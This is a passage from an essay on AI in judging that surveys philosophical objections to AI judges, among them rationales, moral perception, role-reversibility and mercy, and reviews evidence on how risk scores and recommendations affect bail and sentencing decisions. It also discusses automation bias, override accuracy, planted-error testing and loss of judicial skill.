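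The argument also applies to some uses of AI that only assist the judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects to judges who copy payment orders from software into their judgments. By the same reasoning, a judge who has settled her grounds may have AI write them up, but if she signs a draft because it looks plausible, the ruling may have no rationale except the draft's. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts breathalysers and traffic lights because the law makes the demand and the device only supplies a fact that the law refers to. This leaves a loophole, because a legislature could require the bookkeeper to serve whatever term the program prints, and the statute would then provide a rationale of the right kind. Such a statute would be terrible, but for reasons that the argument about rationales does not cover.

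Ebrahimi Afrouzi himself worries most about juries, which convict people without giving reasons. He suggests that jurors decide questions of fact, which don't need a normative rationale, or that each juror has private reasons for their vote. He is not sure either answer works, and accepts that his argument may apply only to trials without a jury.

### Seeing the person in the case

A judge cannot weigh a fact she fails to notice. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (van Grunsven, 2026) uses the term "moral perception" for the everyday ability to see other people as beings with minds and lives that matter, and to respond to them accordingly. A parent uses this ability when she feels her child shiver and wraps the child up. Following the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, van Grunsven thinks people can always get better at it. For example,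 the parent of an autistic child may gradually learn what the child's movements mean.

She argues that modern law, at its best, helps people make this kind of progress. She traces the rule of law partly to a change in how people saw human bodies, which made torture by the state intolerable. Her argument about machines runs roughly as follows:

1. To treat a person justly, a judge has to notice what matters about that person, including things that no rule lists.
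2. Noticing such things takes a being whom other people can affect.
3. Other people cannot affect a machine in this way.
4. So as machines take over judging, courts will get worse at seeing the people in front of them.

The claim that only such a being can notice what matters comes from enactivism, a theory that treats thinking and perceiving as activities of living things with something at stake in their surroundings. On this view, a hungry animal sees an apple as something to grab and eat, without first registering a red object and then working out its worth. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held instead that perception works as a separate module, which passes on information without drawing on most of the person's other knowledge. If he was right, a machine could perhaps collect the facts and leave their evaluation to a later step. Van Grunsven accepts that her view will convince only people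 who reject Fodor's.

Van Grunsven herself raises the obvious objection that judges misperceive some people. Her example is the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. Employers won 92% of the court cases in the Act's first ten years. That figure doesn't prove bias, because employers may have settled the strongest claims and left the weaker ones for judges. But some liberal legislators were worried enough about unequal treatment to back the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which replaced much of the discretion of federal judges with a grid. At least judges can't punish a defendant for his manner when they apply a grid that ignores it. Officials wrote a program, ASSYST, to apply the federal grid.

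Van Grunsven replies that automation keeps the old bias and makes it harder to challenge. A model trained on those disability rulings would learn that employers usually win. She also cites the legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar, who argues that meeting a person can make a judge question an overly broad rule, and that officials who never meet the people they decide about can become indifferent to their suffering. Van Grunsven gives little evidence of how often such meetings improve a decision. A judge who responds to the person in front of her may also be acting on sympathy that she is legally required to set aside.

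The argument also supports a hearing before the person who will decide, which is a narrower requirement than human judging. A judge who sentences the bookkeeper from the papers alone never sees him, and a human clerk's summary could leave out his son as easily as an LLM's could.

This argument restricts assistance more than the argument about rationales does. If a program reduces the bookkeeper to a sum of money, a criminal record and a risk score, the judge may stop looking for anything else, even though the decision is still hers. Van Grunsven therefore thinks it is not enough for the European Union's AI Act to require that the final decision remain "a human-driven activity". She also fears that law schools will teach future judges to handle software at the expense of learning to attend to people. She tentatively suggests some better uses, including a program that acts as a sparring partner.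 A judge would set out her decision, and the program would flag a known kind of misperception, such as harsher sentences for defendants who show no emotion. Van Grunsven also thinks two ideas from other scholars are worth exploring. Mireille Hildebrandt wants developers of legal AI to seek out dissent at every stage of design, and Sylvie Delacroix suggests language models that help lawyers and judges explore different readings of a situation instead of predicting an outcome.

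If enactivism is true, better language models would not weaken the argument against delegating judicial reasoning, because they would still have nothing at stake. If moral perception is partly a matter of picking out relevant facts, a model that reads the whole file and lists every unusual circumstance already does part of that work.

### A judge who could be a defendant

The bookkeeper's judge could one day be a defendant herself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call this role-reversibility and think it matters in its own right:

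1. In a democracy, judgment should be a form of self-rule, so the people who judge should be open to judgment under the same law.
2. This gives judging a sense of "there but for the grace of god".
3. A machine cannot go to prison or lose its home.
4. So a machine should not judge people, even if it would do so better by every other measure.

"Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" argues that people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves, and that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Its main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day face a charge.

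Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, agrees that human judges should be subject to the kinds of rulings they make, but only as a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without meeting this condition. One such end could be to stop judges from favouring people like themselves, and a machine has no income, neighbours or relatives to protect. The citizens and legislators who adopted the machine would also be subject to its rulings. Many human judges, moreover, meet the condition only in theory. A judge with a secure salary could be evicted for unpaid rent, but she has little reason to fear it.

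Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, use the appeal to democracy to defend automation instead. They argue that people are free and equal when nobody dominates them or ranks above them, and that automated systems help by removing the need for officials' discretion. By that standard, a man who has to plead with a stranger for his liberty is already in an unequal position, even if the stranger can easily imagine being in his place. Jotwell's review of the 2019 article notes that automation has become an ideal for many legal scholars.

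In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is "central to the operation of a humane legal system" but impossible to automate, even in principle. If they are right, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection fails for at least one end, mercy. Their position also depends heavily on what mercy is and whether courts should grant it.

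The argument rules out only decisions made by machines. A judge who could herself go to prison may still read any number of recommendations. Taken literally, the argument even allows her to sign them all unread, since she is still vulnerable. To rule that out, its defenders have to insist that the vulnerable person does the judging, which again raises the question of what counts as her own reasoning. Better models would not weaken the argument, because Henderson and Brennan-Marquez wrote it with truly intelligent machines in mind. A machine would need to have something to lose to meet their objection.

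### Judges who make law

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a higher court's ruling on a new point becomes law for later cases. Josef Valvoda and his co-authors build on this in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023). Their argument is short:

1. Common-law judges shape the law as well as apply it.
2. Shaping the law takes abilities that present language models lack, and a model that had them would still raise ethical problems.
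3. So courts should not use such models to automate judges.

Van Grunsven, drawing on Re and Solow-Niederman, describes one of the missing abilities, which is to change values over time. The values of a human bench change as judges mature and new judges replace old ones. A model keeps the values in its training data until somebody updates it. Engineers could schedule the updates, but people may disagree about which new values to choose and how to translate them into a program.

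However, most rulings do not make law. The judgment about the carpet binds only the landlord and the tenant, and a program could decide 10,000 such claims without overruling any precedent. The argument is also weaker in civil-law countries such as Brazil, where judges mainly apply codes, although higher courts there also influence the law.

Making law and applying it are harder to separate than this suggests, because new law often starts in an ordinary case. The Wisconsin ruling described in the previous section, which abandoned an old rule on car accidents in other states, began as one passenger's claim for her injuries. If a program had rejected her claim under the old precedents and she had given up, the state's supreme court could not have used her case to reconsider the rule. Programs can also create rules that nobody has defended. If a program uses a ten-year lifespan for carpets in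 10,000 claims, landlords will soon treat that figure as the law.

Volokh denies that the highest courts are special, and would accept persuasive opinions from a machine even on questions that develop the law. However, an opinion needs authority as well as persuasiveness to make law. A law professor's article may be more persuasive than a supreme court's opinion, but it isn't law, because nobody gave the professor the power to make law. A constitution could give a machine that power, so this objection does not rule out machine-made law.

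This argument also applies to drafts, especially in appeal courts. The law clerk who chose the ground for the tenant's victory in the earlier example was making law, and an LLM that proposed the ground would be doing the same. The argument hardly applies when a judge lets an LLM draft a routine ruling on settled law. Better models would weaken the objection that LLMs lack the ability to make law, since a future model might recognise when a precedent no longer suits the society it governs, but they would still lack the authority to make it.

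### Tasks that demand wisdom

Joseph Weizenbaum, whose DOCTOR program prompted D'Amato's argument about cost, made the broadest objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had asked him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had himself answered "nothing". Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and that some might be correct, but thought those decisions would always rest on grounds no human being should accept.

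Ebrahimi Afrouzi also objects to the grounds, but Weizenbaum's reason was different. He held that the problems a creature faces shape its intelligence, and that human beings face problems no machine ever could. A machine's intelligence would therefore remain alien to human concerns, however powerful it became. He thought tasks that call for wisdom, or for respect and understanding between people, should stay with people.

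Weizenbaum's appeal to wisdom gives courts little help in sorting their work. Sentencing the bookkeeper seems to demand wisdom and calculating a filing fee doesn't, but it is hard to say whether ruling on a request for more time does. Weizenbaum also called McCarthy's question obscene without answering it, and McCarthy could fairly ask him to name what the computer lacks.

Chamberland (2024) argues in *Automating the science and art of judging* that a task must be formalised before a machine can perform it, and that formalising it changes what people take the task to be. Automation strengthens the side of judging that resembles a formal science and weakens the side that resembles an art, which includes emotion. We might therefore give a computer everything we can formalise about judging, then forget that there was anything else. LLMs complicate this argument because they learn from examples,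 including published judgments, and nobody has to write out a theory of judging for them. But those judgments contain only what judges wrote down, which may leave out what influenced them.

D'Amato's point about cost applies to any task reserved for people. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers a similar point by saying that courts are slow because governments underfund them, so nobody has to choose between backlogs and AI judges. Governments can avoid that choice by spending more, but the tenant can't increase the court's budget and may need her $900 this month.

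Weizenbaum's objection covers recommendations as well as decisions. He wrote that only humans should attempt certain acts of thought, and a program attempts one when it proposes 20 months for the bookkeeper, though not when it only finds the sentencing statute. His statements differ on whether better models would matter. In one place he said that we should not *now* give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since we do not now know how to make them wise, and this leaves room for progress. Elsewhere he said that the limit holds however intelligent machines become. This stricter claim holds only if a machine's intelligence really must stay alien to human concerns.

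### The bookkeeper's plea

Brennan-Marquez returned to mercy in a February 2026 lecture. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is undeserved by definition and legal rules cannot fully explain it. The bookkeeper's plea is for mercy in this sense, because he admits that he deserves his 20 months.

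Mercy is hard to automate. Suppose a program suspends one in twenty prison sentences at random. The defendants it selects receive leniency they don't deserve, but this isn't mercy, because nobody has considered their situation and chosen to hold back. Suppose a second program suspends the sentence of anyone who has lost a child in the past year. This rule is humane, but a defendant who meets its condition is entitled to the suspension and so no longer needs mercy.

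An LLM that reads the plea and responds to it differs from both a lottery and a fixed rule. It might produce the same suspended sentence as a merciful judge, with the same kind words. Whether this counts as mercy depends on whether the LLM can withhold punishment for the bookkeeper's sake, which is the same dispute about grounds. So the examples of the lottery and the fixed rule are not enough to show that mercy is impossible to automate "even in principle". The law school's summary of the lecture says only that mercy will be "far harder to automate", which is easier to defend.

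The argument about rationales is less help to a defendant who has just lost his son than one might expect. A judge who spares him prison because of his loss has the kind of reason the argument requires. But a judge who imprisoned him because she disliked his tie would presumably have one too, since even a tyrant's whim counts. Mercy also does not fit easily with a demand for reasons. A merciful judge can say that his loss moved her, but she may not be able to explain why it should keep him at home when other grieving defendants go to prison.

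Moral perception best describes what the bookkeeper is asking for. A judge who watches him speak may grasp what prison would mean for him this year in a way that no form conveys. But suppose another bookkeeper stole the same amount and has also lost his only son, but he is autistic and describes the death in a flat voice. The judge may think him cold and send him to prison. Van Grunsven's own examples include autistic people whom others misread in this way. A program that reminded the judge that both men had lost a son would help her see the second man more clearly.

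Role-reversibility has a similar weakness. A judge can probably imagine herself as a grieving parent with an office job more easily than as a homeless teenager who steals to buy drugs. If mercy depends on judges imagining themselves in the defendant's place, defendants who resemble judges will receive more mercy.

The law-making argument is the least useful in this case, because the judge probably doesn't want to make law. If she publishes her reasons, lawyers will cite them for other bereaved defendants, and her act of mercy may become a rule. Weizenbaum's argument applies more directly, since losing a child is the kind of problem he thought no machine could face. But his argument doesn't settle whether someone who has faced it will sentence more wisely.

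Some critics think a court should refuse the plea for mercy whether a judge or a machine decides it. *Mercy in Context*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, quotes the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who called mercy "a vice—a product of morally dangerous sentimentality". It also cites Dan Markel, who argued that mercy to an offender undermines fair dealing with both offender and victim. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* lists "emotional discipline", the ability to set aside sympathies and antipathies, among the things people want from a judge. If these critics are right, a machine's inability to show mercy is an advantage, and the two bookkeepers should each serve their 20 months. Other prominent thinkers, including the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff, defend mercy.

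A court doesn't have to settle that debate before it buys sentencing software. In this example, the legislature has given judges the power to suspend a sentence and has chosen not to list the grounds. If the court let software impose the guideline sentence automatically, it would abolish that power without a legislative vote. A program that only recommends the guideline sentence leaves the power in place, but it would recommend 20 months whether or not the bookkeeper's son had died. The judge can use that figure as a starting point if she knows it doesn't account for his plea.

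## How machine advice changes judges' decisions

The bookkeeper's judge has the last word on his sentence. Rules that keep a human in charge are based on the assumption that this protects him, but it does so only if her own judgement still affects the outcome. She might impose the program's 20 months without thinking further, or think hard and still choose a sentence closer to 20 months than she would have without seeing that figure. In studies of real courts, judges often departed from risk scores, and using the scores produced little measurable benefit.

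### Automation bias, anchoring and selective override

Automation bias, or accepting a tool's output without enough checking, is a failure of attention. Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen, can affect even a judge who checks everything. Selective override means following the advice in some kinds of case and departing from it in others, which can reflect good sense or prejudice.

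Suppose the bookkeeper has repaid half the money, which should reduce the recommended sentence to 14 months, but the program missed the bank records and still recommends 20. A judge with automation bias imposes 20 months because she never opens the records. An anchored judge reads them and settles on 17 months, although she would have chosen 12 without seeing the program's figure. A judge who overrides selectively might go below the program's figure for office workers and follow it for everyone else.

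Each pattern needs its own test. To measure automation bias, a court can plant errors in the output and see whether judges catch them. To test for anchoring, researchers can give judges the same file with different numbers. Dyevre lists anchoring among the biases that controlled experiments have found in jurors and professional judges, and cites work by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack on how irrelevant numbers influence experts' sentencing. To find selective override, researchers compare defendants who received the same recommendation and see which ones the judges treated differently.

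The rate at which judges agree with a tool does not by itself measure how much the tool changes their decisions. A judge who agrees in 95% of cases may be deferring to it, or the cases may be easy. PBS Wisconsin reported on a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases. The prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond and the defence wanted him released without payment. The official in charge thought it was "a close call" and decided to "go along with" the risk assessment, which meant release. That may have been a sensible way to break a tie or a way to avoid responsibility. To find out how much the score matters, researchers would have to compare hearings like this one with similar hearings where nobody had the score.

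### The Dane County trial

Dane County ran such a comparison from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) write in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that, to their knowledge, it was the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court that requires no payment.

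A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group.

In the early data, judges gave signature bonds to 705 of the 948 people whose scores they saw and to 705 of the 943 whose scores they did not see. Imai and colleagues found that showing judges the scores had little overall effect on their decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. They also found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

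Although the totals matched, decisions in some cases changed. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, whether or not the judge had seen it.

| Decision compared with the recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
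| Signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the advice, which added only 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre reports that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but in this table 70% is the agreement rate for judges who did not see it. Judges who saw the PSA departed from it mainly when it recommended cash bail. They rejected 162 of its 335 cash bail recommendations (48%) but only 70 of its 613 signature bond recommendations (11%).

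It is harder to tell whether the advice improved the decisions. There are two possible mistakes: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, and demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. A court can observe the first but not the second, because nobody knows what a person held to cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Random assignment makes it possible to compare the two groups anyway. Let *c* be the share of people who get cash bail, *r* the share who get a signature bond and then offend, and *w* the share who would offend if everybody got a signature bond. Then:

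share of mistaken decisions = *c* + 2*r* − *w*

Nobody can observe *w*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's share of mistakes from the other's.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in mistakes, whether they looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also estimated that a court that simply followed the PSA would have demanded cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did. Llama 3, an LLM given the same facts about each person, was also harsher than the judges. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and was working from a dozen facts, so its result is weak evidence of how a current model would do with a whole case file.

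Griffin, Danser and colleagues published the final results in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They report that the PSA clearly influenced some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new offence, compared with 27% in the other group. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness also did not change significantly.

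The researchers offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have separated risky people from safe ones very well, since people with different scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect. They estimate that the kind of bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, even excellent advice about bail could not have reduced crime much.

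The trial has two further limits. The lawyers on both sides also saw the PSA whenever the judge did, so it may have changed their arguments as well as the judge's thinking. The same judges decided cases with and without the PSA, so if they learned to guess the score when they didn't have it, the trial would underestimate the PSA's influence.

### Risk scores at sentencing in Virginia

Bail decisions are mostly about risk, while a sentence also has to reflect what the offender deserves. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a tool that Virginia introduced statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud. It identified about a quarter of eligible defendants as having the lowest risk of a new felony conviction. Their sentencing papers had a ticked box on the front recommending an alternative punishment, such as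 probation instead of jail. The score itself was on a later page, where the judge could look it up.

Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for the recommendation. Those who received it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation affected sentencing, but judges followed it for fewer than half of the defendants who received it.

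With the tool, low-risk defendants received shorter sentences and high-risk defendants longer ones, so total incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not change. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Most of these cases ended in guilty pleas, so prosecutors also influenced the results.

Judges' selective overrides explain part of the tool's disappointing results. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool's introduction raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed its recommendations. By overriding the tool, judges partly preserved leniency for youth, a legal value that was not included in the score.

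Other departures are harder to defend. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, the gap between black and white defendants' sentences grew, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac found no such effect across the state as a whole. In the published version of their paper (2024), they conclude that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Following it strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

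Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could raise the recommended maximum sentence but not lower it, yet sentences fell on average. One explanation is that a low score gave judges political cover for shorter sentences. Many judges told the researchers that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a similar pattern among bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if a lenient decision turned out badly. This differs from automation bias and anchoring because a judge may already believe that release is right, and the advice makes it safer for her to act on that belief.

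A 2019 analysis of 22 observational studies, described in Dyevre's 2026 review, found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools, although more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre sees no evidence so far that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, but the good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them in the United States.

### When an override helps

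A judge's freedom to override a tool improves accuracy only if she uses it in the right cases. Suppose a tool is right in 700 of 1,000 bail cases, and judges override it in 24.5% of them, as they did in Dane County when they saw the PSA. That makes 245 overrides. Since there are only two possible outcomes, each override either corrects a mistake or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If *q* is the share of overrides that fall on the tool's mistakes, then:

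correct decisions = 700 + 245 × (2*q* − 1)

| Overrides that fall on the tool's mistakes | Mistakes corrected | Right answers lost | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49 | 196 | 553 |
| 40% | 98 | 147 | 651 |
| 60% | 147 | 98 | 749 |
| 80% | 196 | 49 | 847 |

Overriding the tool increases the number of correct decisions only if more than half of the overrides correct a mistake. A judge who chose cases to override at random would correct a mistake only 30% of the time, and the number of correct decisions would drop to about 600. To improve on the tool, she has to be much better than chance at noticing when it is wrong.

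A better tool is harder for a judge to improve on. If the tool is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, a judge who overrides it 245 times can correct at most 100 mistakes and must change at least 145 right answers to wrong ones. She would finish with at most 855 correct decisions, fewer than the tool alone. To improve on this tool, she would have to override it fewer than 200 times, which is twice the number of its mistakes. A court that improves its software should therefore expect fewer overrides, and a falling override rate is not in itself a sign of automation bias.

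In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured how well bail judges override an algorithm. The cases came from one US city, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most did no better than random. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

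Dyevre reports that the successful judges were much less likely than the unsuccessful ones to release people facing aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of how someone will behave before trial. There were only 62 judges, so these differences are tentative. They are consistent with Manchanda and colleagues' finding that Texas magistrates' unpredictable rulings often rested on facts missing from the court's database. An override is most likely to help when the judge has relevant information that the tool lacks.

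The Dane County judges look better by comparison, because they made fewer mistakes about violent crime than they would have by following the PSA in every case. But only about 5% of the people in the trial went on to commit a violent crime, so release was nearly always correct by this measure. Most of the judges' overrides were releases, which would usually count as correct even if the judges had no special insight.

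The result also depends on how much weight each kind of mistake is given. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated when judges working without the PSA would be preferable to the PSA alone. For violent crime, the judges were preferable if an unnecessary demand for cash bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a signature bond for someone who then committed a violent crime. For missed court dates, an unnecessary demand for cash bail had to count at least 1.63 times as much as a signature bond for someone who then missed court.

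The calculation makes sense only when the judge is deciding the same question the tool was designed to answer. If a Virginia judge spares a 19-year-old prison because of his age and he later reoffends, her decision appears in the table as a mistake. She may have known the risk and thought he deserved a lighter sentence anyway. Sentences and damages also have more than two possible outcomes, so an override can replace one wrong figure with another that is closer to or further from the right one.

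### From scores to drafts

These studies of judges tested scores and simple recommendations. None gave a sitting judge an analysis or draft written by an LLM, and Dyevre's review also leaves out document generation, so the findings may not apply to those uses. A Dane County judge could reject the PSA's recommendation by announcing a different decision, and nothing on the printout looked like a finished ruling. A judge who rejects an LLM's draft has to write another one or at least rework its reasons. The draft also contains facts that the LLM has already selected, so she may be less likely to notice if something is missing.

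*JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM-based reading tool on 16 people without legal training. The tool organises a court judgment into a visual structure, explains it and links each explanation to its source passages. With the tool, participants finished their tasks faster than when reading a PDF, found the work less demanding and felt they understood the decision better. But their scores on questions about the judgment did not reliably differ between the two.

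The sample was small, and judges read files differently from laypeople. Saving time without losing comprehension would also be a benefit. But if judges responded the same way, a judge could feel more certain that she understood a file without understanding it better, and then she might not go back to the agent's message about the stain.

### Recording a view first

One remedy is to have the judge write down a provisional outcome and her main reason before she opens the tool's output. This should limit anchoring, and it helps keep judges' mistakes independent, which matters on a panel. It also makes automation bias less likely, because she has to read the file to write a useful note.

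The evidence is indirect. Dyevre describes a 2019 laboratory experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Seeing a machine's advice led them to change their predictions in only 7% of cases. People seem reluctant to give up a view they have already formed. This reluctance protects a judge's independence, but it could also lead her to defend her first impression when the tool has found something she missed. The participants were not judges deciding real cases, and the advice was a prediction rather than a reasoned argument.

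If every judge recorded a view in a written note before reading the tool's output, the court could also see which rulings changed afterward, and a reviewer could check whether the changes were improvements. The Dane County researchers, by contrast, had to compare two groups of cases to estimate the PSA's effect.

The main drawback of having a judge read the whole file before she sees an AI summary is that the summary then saves her little time, although she can still save time if an LLM writes up the decision. With forty files waiting, she may also record her view on each one as just "landlord, probably" and move on. A note that names the evidence she relied on would be harder to fake.

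### Arguments without a result

A tool could set out the best case for each side and leave the outcome to the judge. In the carpet case, it would give the landlord's argument based on the move-out photographs and the tenant's argument based on the agent's message, but it would not suggest a figure that the judge could anchor on.

Research on recommendations gives this idea some support. In Virginia, defendants just above and just below the cutoff had almost the same risk, so the difference in their sentences came from whether the recommendation box was ticked. Albright likewise found that recommendations have an effect apart from the information behind them. Removing the recommendation should remove that effect.

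But judges would also lose the political cover that recommendations give them. Some who would have released a low-risk defendant on a tool's advice might detain him if they alone were responsible for the decision. A court would see this as a loss only if it thinks its judges are already too cautious.

A tool that recommends no outcome can still favour one side. It might give the landlord three detailed paragraphs and the tenant two vague sentences, or leave out the agent's message. Judges may also ignore material that doesn't tell them what to do, as the eight judges did with explanations of how a different fact would change the PSA's score. The studies show that recommendations influence judges, but not that balanced arguments lead to better rulings. A court could test this on closed cases that experienced judges have reviewed, giving some judges only the arguments and others the same arguments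 with a recommendation.

### Logging agreements and departures

Under many systems, judges must explain a decision only when they depart from the standard answer. Virginia's judges had to give written reasons for any sentence outside the guidelines, and they followed the guidelines about 80% of the time. They did not have to give written reasons for ignoring the risk tool's recommendation of an alternative to jail or prison, and they followed that recommendation less than half the time.

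The two kinds of recommendation differ in other ways, so the paperwork may not have caused the gap. In 2009, Virginia also began to consider judges' compliance with the guidelines when reappointing them, which gave them another reason to comply. Still, the pattern is consistent with the concern that tired judges will agree with recommendations more often if only disagreement requires an explanation.

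Requiring judges to log a reason for following a recommendation, as well as for departing from one, would even out the effort. A judge who follows a recommendation would write a sentence such as "checked the repayment against the bank records". The log should go to someone with no influence over her career. Otherwise it could become a form of supervision, like the deviation alerts that Chinese judges face.

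A court could then look for judges who override well, as Angelova and colleagues did, and learn what they notice. This takes a lot of cases. If a reviewer finds that 12 of a judge's 20 overrides corrected a mistake, her success rate is 60%, but the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, too wide to tell whether she does better than a coin toss. The log also has no record of what would have happened if she had released the people she detained, so the selective labels problem remains.

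### Planted errors

The most direct test of automation bias is to give judges output that contains known mistakes. A court might take 50 closed files, add one error to the summary of each and ask judges to check the summaries. The errors could include an invented precedent, a wrong date or a missing message from a landlord's agent.

The result also helps to estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose the judges catch 30 of the 50 planted errors, or 60%, and also find 12 errors that the tool made itself. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the summaries contained about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 real errors, and the judges missed about eight. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones. Judges can easily look up an invented precedent, but nothing in the summary shows that a message is missing, so a test made up mostly of invented precedents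 would overstate how careful the judges are.

Related evidence comes from recruitment. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance. More experienced recruiters drove the effect. Dell'Acqua concludes that people and AI may sometimes work best together when the AI is less good. One plausible reason is that a tool with visible flaws keeps its users alert.

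A court should not buy a worse tool for this reason, because its mistakes would harm the parties. Planted errors might keep judges alert without that harm, but recruiters choosing candidates are doing a very different task from judges checking a summary, and their AI's flaws were not planted as a test. A court that plants errors should keep them out of live cases, or have someone remove every one before the judge signs. Otherwise a planted error could cause a tenant to lose her $900.

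### Loss of skill

All these remedies assume that the judge can still do the work herself. If software proposes every sentence for ten years, she may get worse at working one out. Suppose that she still overrides the tool in 245 of every 1,000 cases, as in the earlier example, but the share of her overrides that correct the tool's mistakes falls from 60% to 40% over that time. The number of correct decisions then falls from 749 to 651, fewer than the 700 the tool would get right by itself. Because her override rate hasn't changed, she would look as independent as ever in the court's figures.

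The Virginia study is somewhat reassuring because judges there appeared to use the scores less over time. Dyevre takes this as evidence against growing automation bias, and calls for more long-term research. But the Virginia tool left judges most of their work, including reading the papers and choosing a sentence. An LLM that summarises the file, proposes the outcome and drafts the reasons takes away much more of their practice.

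New judges may never acquire the skill in the first place. Twenty years of deciding deposit claims unaided teaches a judge what a weak inventory looks like, but a career spent editing drafts may not. The younger workers at the Shizuoka factory were in a similar position, operating machines they had not helped to design. Dell'Acqua's finding that experienced recruiters drove the improvement is weak evidence that people need some expertise of their own to work well with a flawed tool.

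A court can protect these skills by having judges decide some cases without the tool. Dane County did this during the trial, when its judges decided about half of the eligible cases without the PSA. In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from 3 January 2020 the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody, four years before the researchers reported that the PSA had made no difference to outcomes. The change ended judges' regular practice without the PSA and the comparison that could have revealed a loss of skill.

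A court could instead withhold its tool from a random tenth of cases. If the quality of those decisions fell from year to year while the cases stayed much the same, the judges would probably be losing skill. Defendants might object that they are missing out on a helpful tool, but that objection is weak when nobody has shown that the tool helps, as with the PSA in Dane County. When a tool clearly improves decisions, the court can have its judges practise on closed files instead.

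## What the parties are owed: a hearing, reasons and a chance to contest

A court owes the parties a hearing, reasons for its ruling and a chance to challenge the material behind it. The tests in the previous section measure only whether rulings are correct, but a tenant who receives the right amount can still have a complaint, for instance if the judge never looked at her photographs. Software can undermine all three duties even when it makes the judge more accurate.

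### Taking part in a decision

Lon Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, starts from how people take part in the decisions that affect them. They take part in a contract by agreeing to it, in an election by voting, and in adjudication by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. People argue over contracts and elections too, but nobody has to listen. A good campaigner may sway thousands of voters, yet the law guarantees her only her own vote. Fuller remarks that we don't condemn a voter who falls asleep in front of the television the way we would a judge who sleeps through the lawyers' arguments.

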